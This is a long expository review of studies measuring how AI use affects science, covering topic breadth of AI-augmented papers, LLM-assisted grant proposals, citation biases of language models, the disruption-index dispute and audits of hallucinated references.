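| Earlier impact | Average citations of non-AI papers | Below 0.1 |
| Earlier novelty | Disruption score of non-AI papers | Below 0.1 |
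| Funding priority | How often funders supported AI papers in the topic | Below 0.1 |
| Data abundance | Frequency of words such as "data" and "dataset" | 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 in 2015–2022, 0.43 since 2023 |

(A disruption score is higher when later papers cite a work without also citing the work it built on.)

The team concludes that AI use moves toward topics with plenty of data. This is plausible, since machine learning needs data, and data availability is the only one of the four features with a clear correlation. But even the highest correlation, 0.43, accounts for only about 18% of the variation. The measure also counts words rather than datasets, and researchers who use AI have a particular reason to write "dataset". A topic that adopts AI may also collect more data as a result, so some of the correlation could come from AI's effect on data.

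It is also unclear whether data abundance explains the contraction. The team sorted topics into ten tiers by each feature and compared AI and non-AI papers within each tier. AI papers had a smaller knowledge extent in every tier, which supports the team's claim that the finding is robust. But if AI papers were narrower only because they are concentrated in data-rich topics, the gap should have mostly disappeared among topics with similar amounts of data. So data abundance may help explain where researchers use AI, while something else, such as shared method vocabulary, may account for much of the narrowness.

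The team found almost no correlation between a topic's earlier impact and AI use. This doesn't rule out popularity as a cause, because they measured citations per paper and not the number of researchers. e-mc2.gr describes the team's hypothesis of a feedback loop, in which popular problems lead people to build large datasets, the datasets attract AI, and the resulting advances attract more scientists. The hypothesis and the finding could both be true if a popular problem is one that many people work on.

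Hao and colleagues also tested whether breadth is good for a field. Across 252 sub-fields, knowledge extent had almost no correlation with citations or disruption. They infer that a wide range of topics is harmless and probably beneficial. But the result also implies that narrower sub-fields did no worse on these two measures, so it provides no evidence that a contraction would do harm.

### Concentration by topic label

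Another way to measure breadth is to count the papers on each named topic. Castro-Torres and colleagues did this for 46 fields across all branches of research, including the social sciences and humanities. In most fields, the share of works in the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher for works that used AI than for other works. Entropy, a measure of how widely works are spread over topics, was also lower for works that used AI. Works with non-AI methods and works with no reported method did not appear to differ from each other.

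This difference is larger and more tangible than 4.63%, and it comes from a separate way of identifying AI papers. It also agrees with the earlier study by Duede and colleagues, which found that papers with AI terms had more similar embeddings than papers without them.

But topic labels can also reflect the methods that papers share. OpenAlex assigns topics by analysing a paper's text, and some of its topics are AI techniques. Hao and colleagues report that "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" is among the most prominent topics of AI papers in medicine. A paper on skin cancer and one on broken bones could both receive that label because of their method. Removing the topics that name a technique and recalculating the shares would show how much of the 20 points remains. The lack of a gap between the two non-AI groups does not rule out an effect of shared methods, because the "non-AI methods"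 group mixes many unrelated methods.

AI's effects look more favourable in measures of individual papers. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* studied more than a million publications and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for novelty and citation impact combined. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at recombining existing knowledge, while those that adapted AI to a problem in their field did relatively better at introducing new phrases.

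This is consistent with the finding that AI papers are narrower as a group, because novelty scores compare a paper with earlier work, while knowledge extent and entropy compare the papers in a group with each other. If ten teams are each the first to apply the same neural network to a different disease, each paper makes a new combination, yet the ten papers resemble one another.

### Trends in the whole literature

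Two studies from 2026 come closer to the question of whether science itself has narrowed, because they follow all papers over time. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year they drew random pairs of papers and measured how much their terminology differed, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each term in two papers and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the distance is

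$$d = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log_2\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log_2\frac{Q_t}{M_t}}$$

The distance between two papers is 0 if their terms have identical shares and 1 if they have no terms in common. A paper split equally between "malaria" and "bed net" is 0.71 from one split equally between "malaria" and "vaccine". If a journal then makes both papers mention their "Creative Commons" licence as often as each of their other terms, the distance falls to 0.58, although the research has not changed.

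Bekkerman and colleagues found this effect on a large scale. The average distance was nearly flat in physics and mathematics but fell in the health and life sciences, much more steeply after 2022. The team found that many of the most common terms came from standard statements about licensing, data and authors' contributions. Removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the decline, which had looked like an effect of language models.

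This is the clearest demonstration so far that shared wording can be mistaken for shared topics. But the team looked for boilerplate where they had seen a suspicious decline, and some of the phrases they removed may also occur in research text. They did not filter computer science, where distances fell at a nearly constant rate from 2015. They attribute that decline to the field's convergence on areas such as deep learning. Some of it could also reflect formatting, because in their data, computer science papers adopted a standard layout over the same period. Either way, the decline began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021.

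In *The dual impact of generative AI on research*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues grouped 24.3 million publications from 2020 to 2024 into topics and found no significant change in the variety of topics or in the structure of the links between them. However, papers related to generative AI increased significantly within the most prominent topics. They interpret this as attention shifting within established areas. The increase would show a shift towards prominent topics only if papers related to generative AI increased faster there than elsewhere. The data also cover only two full years after ChatGPT's release, which is too short for many new projects to reach publication.

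These results are compatible with the narrower range of AI-augmented papers, because a small group of similar papers barely affects the average distance between random pairs. If 5% of papers used AI, only one random pair in 400 would consist of two AI papers.

### Grant proposals

Grant proposals show what researchers intend to study before they publish anything. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies proposals to the two main US funders of academic science, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It covers about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones, and the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards, all for grants starting between 2021 and 2025. The study measures the use of LLMs to help write these texts, not the use of AI as a research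 method.

The team used the mixture model of Liang and colleagues to estimate the share of LLM-modified sentences in each abstract. For grants starting in 2023 or later, they calculated the average distance between each abstract's embedding and those of all grants the same agency funded the year before. They ranked these distances within each agency and year, so a grant at the 90th percentile was more distinctive than 90% of the others.

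More LLM-assisted text was associated with lower distinctiveness in all four datasets. An NSF award at the 75th percentile of LLM use ranked about five percentile points lower in distinctiveness than one at the 25th, and the difference for NIH awards was about four points. These are modest differences, equivalent to a grant moving from the 50th percentile to the 45th or 46th.

Qian and colleagues compared grants by the same investigator, which is a stronger design than comparing AI users with non-users. The effect would not appear merely because scientists who always propose safe projects also tend to use LLMs. But the same investigator might use an LLM more heavily for a routine proposal than for a daring one. The team acknowledges this and does not claim that LLM use caused the difference.

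They also tested whether the model's style alone could make proposals look alike. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021 and found that average distinctiveness hardly changed. The studies of AI-augmented papers lack this kind of test, which is valuable. However, they compared the rewritten abstracts with grants from before ChatGPT, whereas a proposal from 2025 is compared with grants from 2024, many of which contain LLM-assisted text. A shared style could make those look more alike, and the test would miss this effect. Rewriting the comparison grants as well would test for it.

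The results held when the team removed AI terms from its estimation of LLM use, so the estimates weren't merely picking up proposals about AI. But this check left AI terms in the embeddings, and investigators who used LLMs may still have looked less distinctive because they proposed fashionable AI projects.

At NIH, high LLM use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher than low use. NSF showed no significant association. If NIH reviewers favour proposals that resemble recent awards, their choices could add to the narrowing, but the study did not test that explanation. Proposals with more LLM text did not differ more from the investigator's own earlier proposals, which suggests that investigators were not leaving their specialities to work on what others were studying.

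Qian and colleagues rank the distinctiveness of grants by percentile within each year. These ranks always average about 50, so they can show that grants with more LLM text are less distinctive than others, but not that grants as a whole have become more alike. They therefore go beyond their comparison when they write that the portfolio of grants is shifting towards the centre of recently funded work. The claim that science shrank by 4.63% also goes beyond the comparison behind it.

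The lack of a clear change in the biomedical literature is harder to reconcile with the grant results than with the results on AI-augmented papers. Few biomedical papers use AI as a method, but Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of the biomedical papers in their 2025 sample had some LLM-assisted text. If such assistance strongly narrowed topics, Bekkerman and colleagues should have found more than a small decline after filtering. The effect may be too small for their measure to detect, or it may not have appeared yet, because a project that NIH funded in 2024 may publish most of its papers after the study's data end in 2025.

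## Measuring how AI changes what gets cited

AI can change citations in two ways. Papers that use AI as a research method may attract citations differently from other papers, and researchers who write with language models may choose different works to cite. An audit has to measure these effects separately.

### Citations to papers that use AI

Hao and colleagues found that AI-augmented papers in the natural sciences received 98.7% more citations a year than other papers, a simple difference between averages. *Translating AI into scientific impact* instead compares papers outside computer science that cite AI research with those that don't. In its analysis of 12.8 million papers, those with at least one AI reference received about 6.5% more citations over five years, after adjusting for field, year, team size, the length of the reference list and the first author's citation record.

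Even that association depends on the statistical model. In a version that also includes the share of AI references and lets the effect of that share level off, a single AI reference makes almost no difference. A paper with 10% AI references is expected to get about 14% more citations than one with none, and the gain peaks at a share of about 56%. Papers from institutions with middling AI expertise gained the most. The sample covers only 360 institutions with a sustained record in AI, so it provides little evidence about universities without one.

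Hao and colleagues also examined how the papers that cite an AI paper relate to each other. Follow-on engagement is the share of possible citations among these papers that actually exist. If *n* papers cite the same work, and there are *k* citations among them, it is

$$EG = \frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

Follow-on engagement measures how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. Five such papers form ten pairs, and if the later paper cites the earlier one in three of those pairs, follow-on engagement is 30%. Hao and colleagues found that follow-on engagement was 22% lower for AI papers, and concluded that AI research forms "lonely crowds" around popular topics.

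However, this ratio tends to fall as a paper gains citations. Suppose each citing paper cites one other member of the group, on average. Engagement is then 20% for a paper with 11 citing papers and 10% for one with 21, although the citing authors behave the same way. AI papers attract about twice as many citations as others, and the methods section describes no adjustment for this. Citations to AI papers also build up faster after publication, and papers that appear at nearly the same time can hardly cite each other. Comparing papers with the same number of citations, gathered over the same period, would show how much of the 22% remains.

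The team's evidence that lonely crowds duplicate work is weaker. Among 590 million pairs of papers that cited a common work, about 9% also cited each other. The closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 76.5% closer in the embedding space than the closest pairs that did. But there were ten times as many pairs that didn't, so their minimum distance would probably be smaller by chance. Two database records of the same paper, such as a preprint and its journal version, would also look like near-identical papers that don't cite each other. The comparison also wasn't between AI and non-AI papers.

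Citations to AI papers are also more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, measures this inequality. With $x_i$ as the citations to paper *i* and $\bar{x}$ as the average over *n* papers, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Four papers with 0, 1, 2 and 7 citations have a Gini coefficient of 0.55. The coefficient would be 0 if all four had the same number of citations, and 0.75 if one paper had all ten. Hao and colleagues report Gini coefficients of 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for others, with 22% of AI papers receiving 80% of the citations.

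Differences in the papers' ages could explain part of this gap. If ten papers each gain one citation a year, and nine are a year old while the tenth is ten years old, their citation counts have a Gini coefficient of 0.43. A sample of AI papers likewise contains many young papers and few old ones, and the methods section doesn't mention adjusting for age.

### What people read and cite with a language model's help

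Kusumegi and colleagues studied how language models affect reading by using the launch of Bing Chat in February 2023, which added a GPT-4 chatbot to Microsoft's search engine. In logs of 246 million arXiv views and downloads, they compared the change among readers arriving from Bing with the change among those arriving from Google, a design called difference-in-differences. Suppose Bing's readers opened books on 10 of every 1,000 visits before the launch and 14 afterwards, while Google's readers went from 10 to 11. The estimated effect would be (14/10)/(11/10) − 1, an increase of 27%.

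The team then compared authors' reference lists before and after they adopted LLMs with those of non-users, using 101.6 million citations.

| Outcome | arXiv readers from Bing, relative to Google | LLM adopters' references, relative to non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 26.3% more | 11.9% more |
| Median age of works | 0.18 years younger | 0.379 years younger |
| Citations to those works | Fewer | 2.34% lower |

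The Bing comparison has the great advantage of not requiring anyone to detect AI-written text. But the logs record only that a reader came from Bing, not whether the reader used the chatbot. The launch may also have drawn new people to Bing, such as students looking for textbooks, and the main text gives no separate result for readers who used Bing both before and after the launch.

The evidence from reference lists is closer to what a citation audit needs, but it depends on adoption dates inferred from flagged abstracts. An author might also have started using a language model when moving to a new topic with a younger literature. The increase in citations to books was not statistically significant on SSRN.

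The findings on age and popularity are linked, because younger works have had less time to collect citations. If cited works are typically six years old and gain citations at a steady rate, making them 0.379 years younger would lower their counts by about 6%, more than the measured 2.34%. Adopters might therefore be citing works that are slightly more popular for their age. The main text defines impact as the average log citation count, with no adjustment for age, so the lower counts are weak evidence that LLMs lead authors to neglected work.

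### What language models cite when asked

Experiments on the models themselves mostly find a preference for highly cited work. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues had language models suggest references, without a search engine, for AI conference papers published after GPT-4's training data ended. The suggestions resembled the papers' actual references but leaned further towards highly cited work. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025) found the same preference in 274,951 references that GPT-4o suggested for 10,000 papers from many fields.

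The measured size of AI's bias toward highly cited work depends on the baseline. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the real works they cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. But researchers also prefer well-known work, so comparing models with a field's median overstates their bias.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a better baseline. They removed 63,944 sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers and had six models write a replacement for each, with the same number of references. The models saw the neighbouring sentences, the section heading and the paper's title, venue and year. The team also classified each citation as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. For supporting citations, the works DeepSeek chose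 had about 4.5 times as many citations as those cited in the original papers. For contrasting citations, the bias towards highly cited works was much smaller, and two models chose works that were less cited than the originals.

Only 39.5% to 81.9% of the models' references matched a database record, compared with 86.7% of the authors'. The analysis leaves out the unmatched references, many of which were invented or garbled. If models name famous works more accurately than obscure ones, this omission exaggerates their bias toward famous works.

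Experiments differ on whether models prefer newer or older papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises the earlier results as a preference for recent works, while Liu and colleagues found that models chose older ones, especially for contrasting citations, where the gap was 1.6 to 3.3 years. They also found that about 7% to 10% of human authors' citations were to themselves or direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of the models'.

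The models were also less critical. Contrasting citations made up 19% of the authors' citations and 11% to 17% of the models', and giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference. But a model that sees only one sentence on either side of a gap may not know that the author disagreed with anyone. People guessing from the same context would also miss some disagreements, so they would be a fairer baseline than the original authors.

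In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference persists when a model doesn't have to remember any references. They gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 and let them cite at most ten from each set. The papers had real titles and abstracts but invented authors and years, and no citation counts. The most popular tenth of the pool received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from different companies largely favoured the same papers, and even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess over random choice.

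Hiding citation counts does not fully hide a paper's fame, because a model may recognise the title from its training data. Alemohammad and colleagues accept that the models' shared preference could come from absorbed citation habits or from a common judgment of what a citable paper looks like. The eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no such concentration, but one of them completed most of the 53 sets, and hurried choices would also be nearly random. The pool covered a single topic. Without the limit of ten, the models cited most of the papers they were given and showed no detectable favouritism.

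### How both results can be true

A language model can favour famous papers while its users cite slightly less famous ones. The experiments measure what a model suggests, but a reference list combines the suggestions an author accepted with works the author found elsewhere. Many adopters probably use the model only to polish sentences. Bing Chat also searched the web, so it could find little-known works that a model without web search wouldn't suggest.

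A small amount of copying would be hard to detect. If adopters take 3% of their references from a model, and those references have four times as many citations as the ones they choose themselves, the average log citation count rises by 0.03 × ln 4 = 0.042, or about 4%. If younger references lower it by 6%, as in the earlier example, the net fall is about 2%, close to what Kusumegi and colleagues measured. Their result is good evidence against wholesale copying of famous references, but not against a modest bias toward them.

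Their data also end in June 2024, before tools that search the literature at length and draft whole reviews became available. An author who leaves the entire reference list to such a tool has much less chance to offset its biases.

### The disruption index

Researchers also use citations to judge whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. The disruption index, also called the CD index, divides later papers into three groups. $N_F$ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself:

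$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

Suppose five later papers cite a paper, its references, or both. Three cite only the paper, one cites both the paper and one of its references, and one cites only a reference. The index is (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. It ranges from −1, when all the later papers cite both the paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when they all cite only the paper.

In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) analysed about two million full-text PubMed Central articles published from 2021 to 2024. They used a mixture model to estimate the share of AI-written text in each article, and compared the work of the same author in the same field across years. Their main index leaves out $N_R$, so the example would score (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. They also used entropy to measure how widely each paper's references were spread over 26 fields.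 The table shows the estimated change in each outcome if the AI-written share rose from 0 to 100%, with citations counted for 18 months after publication.

| Year | Disruption index | Spread of references over fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −0.165 | 1.277 |
| 2022 | −0.002 | 1.225 |
| 2023 | 0.274 | 0.739 |
| 2024 | 0.335 | 0.455 |

In 2024, a paper with ten percentage points more AI-written text would score about 0.03 higher on disruption. Yan and Ni associate the reversal with the spread of language models after 2022, but do not claim that AI caused it.

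The timing is less convincing than Yan and Ni suggest. The estimate for disruption rose by 0.163 between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and this was more than half of the rise in the following year. Yet their placebo test on 2021 and 2022 alone reported a change of only 0.001. The samples differ somewhat, but with standard errors of around 0.01 the two results are very hard to reconcile.

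What the AI score measures also changed. In 2021 it could reflect little except style. Elazar and Antoniak found that a similar model gave high scores to review papers written before ChatGPT, and reviews tend to cite many works from many fields. If the 2021 articles include some reviews, that could explain why high AI scores went with broader references and lower disruption. Both associations would weaken once authors began using language models for ordinary papers. This could explain why the figures for breadth declined. Those figures remain positive, so they don't show that AI-assisted papers draw on fewer fields than others. Weakening alone would not make the association with disruption positive.

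Shorter reference lists could raise a paper's disruption index. Suppose a later paper that cites an article has a 2% chance of also citing each of its references, independently. The expected value of the simplified index is −0.11 with 40 references and 0.09 with 30. Choosing less-cited references would also raise the index, because later authors rarely cite those works. Yan and Ni adjusted for team size but not for the number of references, because the references are part of the index. This is a reasonable choice for measuring the total association, but it leaves open whether AI-assisted papers displaced earlier ideas or just listed fewer sources.

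### Missing references and the dispute in *Nature*

The index is also sensitive to errors in the database. Suppose the paper in the five-paper example has two references, X and Y. One later paper cites both that paper and Y, and another cites only X.

| References in the database | $N_F$ | $N_B$ | $N_R$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y (correct) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| X only | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
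| None | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X, Y and a famous work matched by mistake | 2 | 2 | 16 | 0 |

In the last row, one of the three papers that had cited only the focal paper also cites the famous work, as do 15 unrelated papers. A hallucinated reference that matches no record usually has no effect, but if it replaces a real reference, it acts like a missing one. If the database links it to the wrong paper, it can lower the index.

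Missing references are central to a dispute about whether science has become less disruptive. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption index of papers and patents had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a software fault had omitted 972,161 papers with an index of exactly 1 from a chart but not from the averages. In SciSciNet, a free database they used in place of the original, 97% of papers with that index had no recorded references. They opened 100 of these papers and found that 93 did contain references.

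Missing references are more common in older records, so better record-keeping can look like declining disruption. If papers with no recorded references score 1 and all others score 0, a drop in the share of such papers from 20% in an early year to 2% in a later year lowers the average score from 0.20 to 0.02.

*Nature* published the critique on August 12, 2026, with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. The critique's new title said only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. The critics' university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), nevertheless announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while Park's business school, INSEAD, announced that the decline remains large.

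In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, a preprint of their reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) make three main arguments. When they excluded every paper without recorded references from SciSciNet, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they kept these papers in their original data but adjusted for the missing references, the index fell by 0.082, which is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that SciSciNet is a poor substitute for Web of Science, their original source. Of the 100 papers the critics sampled, 48 were in Web of Science, which had correctly recorded references for 45.

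The last argument is strong because it means the figure of 93 in 100 can't be applied to the original study. But Holst and colleagues also reconstructed the Web of Science analysis, and most of the decline vanished when they removed papers with an index of 1. Removing those papers also discards any genuinely disruptive ones with that score, and Funk told The Economist that the reconstruction was faulty.

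The remaining decline is also harder to interpret than its size suggests. Most papers have very similar scores, so small changes move them a long way in the rankings. By the reply's figures, an increase of 0.082 is enough to lift a median paper to the 93rd percentile. Excluding papers without recorded references, or adjusting for them, doesn't correct the scores of papers that are missing only some references, like the one that scores 0.8 in the table. Missing references probably caused a substantial part of the original decline, but the size of the remainder is unsettled.

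The disruption index would still be disputed even if citation records were complete. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that growth in the number of papers and references distorts the index over time. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject its use as a measure of innovation altogether. Later authors might, for instance, cite a paper instead of its sources, which would raise its score, simply because it summarises them well.

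The articles Yan and Ni analyzed are too recent for the gaps in old records to matter much, but their citation data come from the Walden version of OpenAlex, which also lacks some references. Year-by-year adjustments correct for gaps that affect all papers equally, but not for gaps that are more common among AI-assisted papers. Auditors could count the references in each article's full text and repeat the analysis on the articles whose reference lists in OpenAlex are complete.

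## Counting references to works that do not exist

Some recent papers cite works that do not exist. A language model asked for a reference can make up a plausible title, authors and journal without looking anything up. These hallucinated references are unusually good evidence of AI use, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists but not whether AI wrote a given sentence. People also seem to invent references very rarely. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, know of no reported case of someone doing so.

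A hallucinated reference doesn't prove that the paper's authors used AI, because they may have copied it. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that one non-existent paper had an entry in Google Scholar and citations from at least two real papers.

### From reference lists to an estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in five steps:

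1. They extracted the references from authors' source files, PDFs and existing databases.
2. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them.
3. They checked many of the unmatched references by hand and found two main causes: the source was not academic, or the software had extracted the title badly.
4. They used a language model to set aside the non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and to repair the titles, which cut it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for real works that the index lacked.
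5. They subtracted the unmatched share in papers from before language models were widely used, which reflects ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases.

If a month's papers contain $N$ references, $u$ is the share that remains unmatched, and $u_0$ is the earlier share, the last step amounts to

$$\text{hallucinated references} = N\,(u - u_0)$$

For PubMed Central in August 2025, the excess $u - u_0$ was 0.27% and the estimated number of hallucinated references was 8,140, which implies about three million references in total that month.

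The earlier rate of invalid references has to be subtracted even when people have confirmed every case. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million references from AI and computer security conferences and verified each suspicious one by hand. It found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and 1.61% of those from 2025, so the earlier rate accounts for more than half of the 2025 figure. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, possibly because OpenReview's citation button supplied it.

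Errors in extracting references can inflate the count of fabricated ones. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 surveys of research on language models could not be traced to an existing work. İlter withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026). The software had read the references from PDFs, where it ran identifiers together with the text after them and treated pieces of tables as references. None of the 939 flagged references was fabricated. When İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated.

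### Why two audits differ by a factor of 36

Two large audits appeared in May 2026. One was by Zhao's team, and the other was *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026).

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central | 2.5 million from PubMed Central |
| Period | January 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
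| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million of 125.6 million |
| What counts | Unmatched titles in excess of the earlier rate | Individual references that fail every check |
| Result | 146,932 in 2025, if the trend to August continued | 4,046 in the whole period |

Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one of every 458 from 2025 and one of every 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026.

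The preprint servers explain only a small part of the gap between the totals. PubMed Central accounts for 64% of the hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025, and their figure for that month alone is twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in three years. At about 51 references per paper, a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,390 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues report 51.3 per 10,000 for the last quarter of 2025, which is lower by a factor of 27.

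Most of this difference probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each of its records. A work that does not exist has no such number, so a hallucinated reference could enter the audit only with a number that belonged to another paper. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) report similar mismatches in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, where 21 of the 33 digital identifiers that GPT-4o gave for invented works belonged to unrelated articles. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' software may also attach the number of the most similar real paper.

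Hallucinated references without a number were among the 23% that the audit left out. Topaz and colleagues describe that group as mostly websites, books and other works that PubMed doesn't index. Even if all the hallucinated references the audit missed were in that group, they would make up only about 1.2% of it and could easily have gone unnoticed.

The matching rules widen the gap between the two studies' estimates. Topaz and colleagues put each suspicious reference through automatic filters, a language model and four databases, and any of these steps could discard a reference that was in fact hallucinated. In a hand-checked sample of 500, the system's precision was 91%, but the team did not measure recall. Zhao and colleagues do not need to decide whether any particular reference is hallucinated, so they lose fewer cases this way.

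Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, partly because they check only titles and so miss references that pair a real title with invented authors. But their method assumes that the rate of ordinary matching failures hasn't changed. If authors now cite more software, blog posts or very recent preprints, that rate may have risen. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would account for more than a third of the excess in PubMed Central.

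İlter's 0.14% is also well below Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.39% for arXiv, even though İlter studied surveys about language models, whose authors probably use the models heavily. But 11 of the 13 fabricated references İlter found came from two papers, so a sample of 50 papers is too small to show whether the arXiv estimate is too high. The count by Topaz and colleagues is almost certainly far too low, while the estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high or too low.

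The two audits agree much better on the trend. Zhao and colleagues found the steepest rise from mid-2024 in all four collections, and arXiv subfields with more signs of LLM-assisted text tended to have higher rates (a correlation of 0.44). Topaz and colleagues may understate the growth. If their false flags occurred at a constant rate, about 1.5 of the roughly four references per 10,000 papers that they counted as fabricated in 2023 were wrongly flagged. Subtracting that number from the rate in each period would change their estimated increase from twelvefold to twentyfold.

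### How many flags survive a check by hand

Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. In both studies, as in those by Xu's team and İlter, most of the references or papers that software flagged were false positives.

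| Study | Checked by hand | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Qiu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 | 29% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 | 10% |
| Denny and colleagues | 464 references | 30 | 6% |
| İlter | 326 references | 13 | 4% |

(The 739 include some real works cited with wrong details.)

Denny and colleagues also recorded why the authors listed in 828 references did not seem to match the publisher's record. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the PDF but garbled in the publisher's database. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were working-group and similar reports, which people cite in many different forms.

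All 30 confirmed hallucinations were in papers from 2025 and 2026. This timing is good evidence that language models produced them, because human carelessness would have produced some in the earlier papers too. They came from only 14 papers, though, and one contained seven.

At the language-processing conferences, the number of papers with a confirmed hallucination rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Only 5% of papers with one flagged reference had a confirmed hallucination, compared with 61% of those with four and all of those with nine or more. An organiser with little time could therefore start with the papers that have several flags, but stopping there would miss the 123 of the 295 confirmed papers that had only one.

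These figures also allow a rough test of the method of subtracting an earlier error rate. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with a flag rose by 3.8 percentage points, while the share with a confirmed hallucination rose by 2.3, so subtraction would have overstated the confirmed increase by about 60%. Some of the difference may be hallucinations that the team's cautious check missed, but ordinary matching errors may also have become more common. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues depends on the rate of those errors staying constant.

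Flags also miss hallucinated references that are partly real. Seventeen of the 30 in computing education combined a real title with false authors, so a search by title alone would not have caught them. Nine of İlter's 13 were distorted versions of real works, and two of those had the real work's correct arXiv number.

Programs that authors and editors can run themselves have the same difficulties. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five such programs on 71 sound references and 33 with problems. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. The other four wrongly flagged between 20 and 53. Running such a program cost only about four cents per paper in one large scan, according to Russinovich (2026), *Phantom References*. Most of the work is in checking the flags, which took 16 people about a month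 for the 2,530 references in *GhostCite*.

### Who receives the false credit

A hallucinated reference often names real people. Denny and colleagues found a real paper on AI code generation attributed to three prominent computing education researchers who had not written it. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, has also been credited with a work that does not exist.

Zhao and colleagues tried to link the names in arXiv papers' unmatched references to profiles of real authors. To avoid confusing people who share a name, they accepted a link only when the citing paper was close to the person's work in an embedding space. The names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match anyone. Those that did match belonged to people with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the authors in comparable real references. The share of male names was 6.4 percentage points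 higher, which the team calls suggestive.

The apparent tendency of invented references to name prolific researchers fits the preference for famous work that experiments have found in language models, but the way names are matched to author profiles could exaggerate it. A name on a real paper matches its author's own profile, whereas an invented name can match only by coincidence. A coincidence is more likely with someone who has published on many subjects, because more citing papers will be close to that person's work. Shuffling the names in real references would provide a placebo test of whether accidental matches also favour prolific people.

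The real references in papers with hallucinated references also leaned more towards prominent authors than reference lists of the same length from the same month and subfield. This evidence avoids the problem of accidental matches. Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM adopters in general tended slightly towards less-cited work, but a paper with a hallucinated reference is more likely to contain references that came from a model. Inexperienced authors may also cite famous names more often even without AI.

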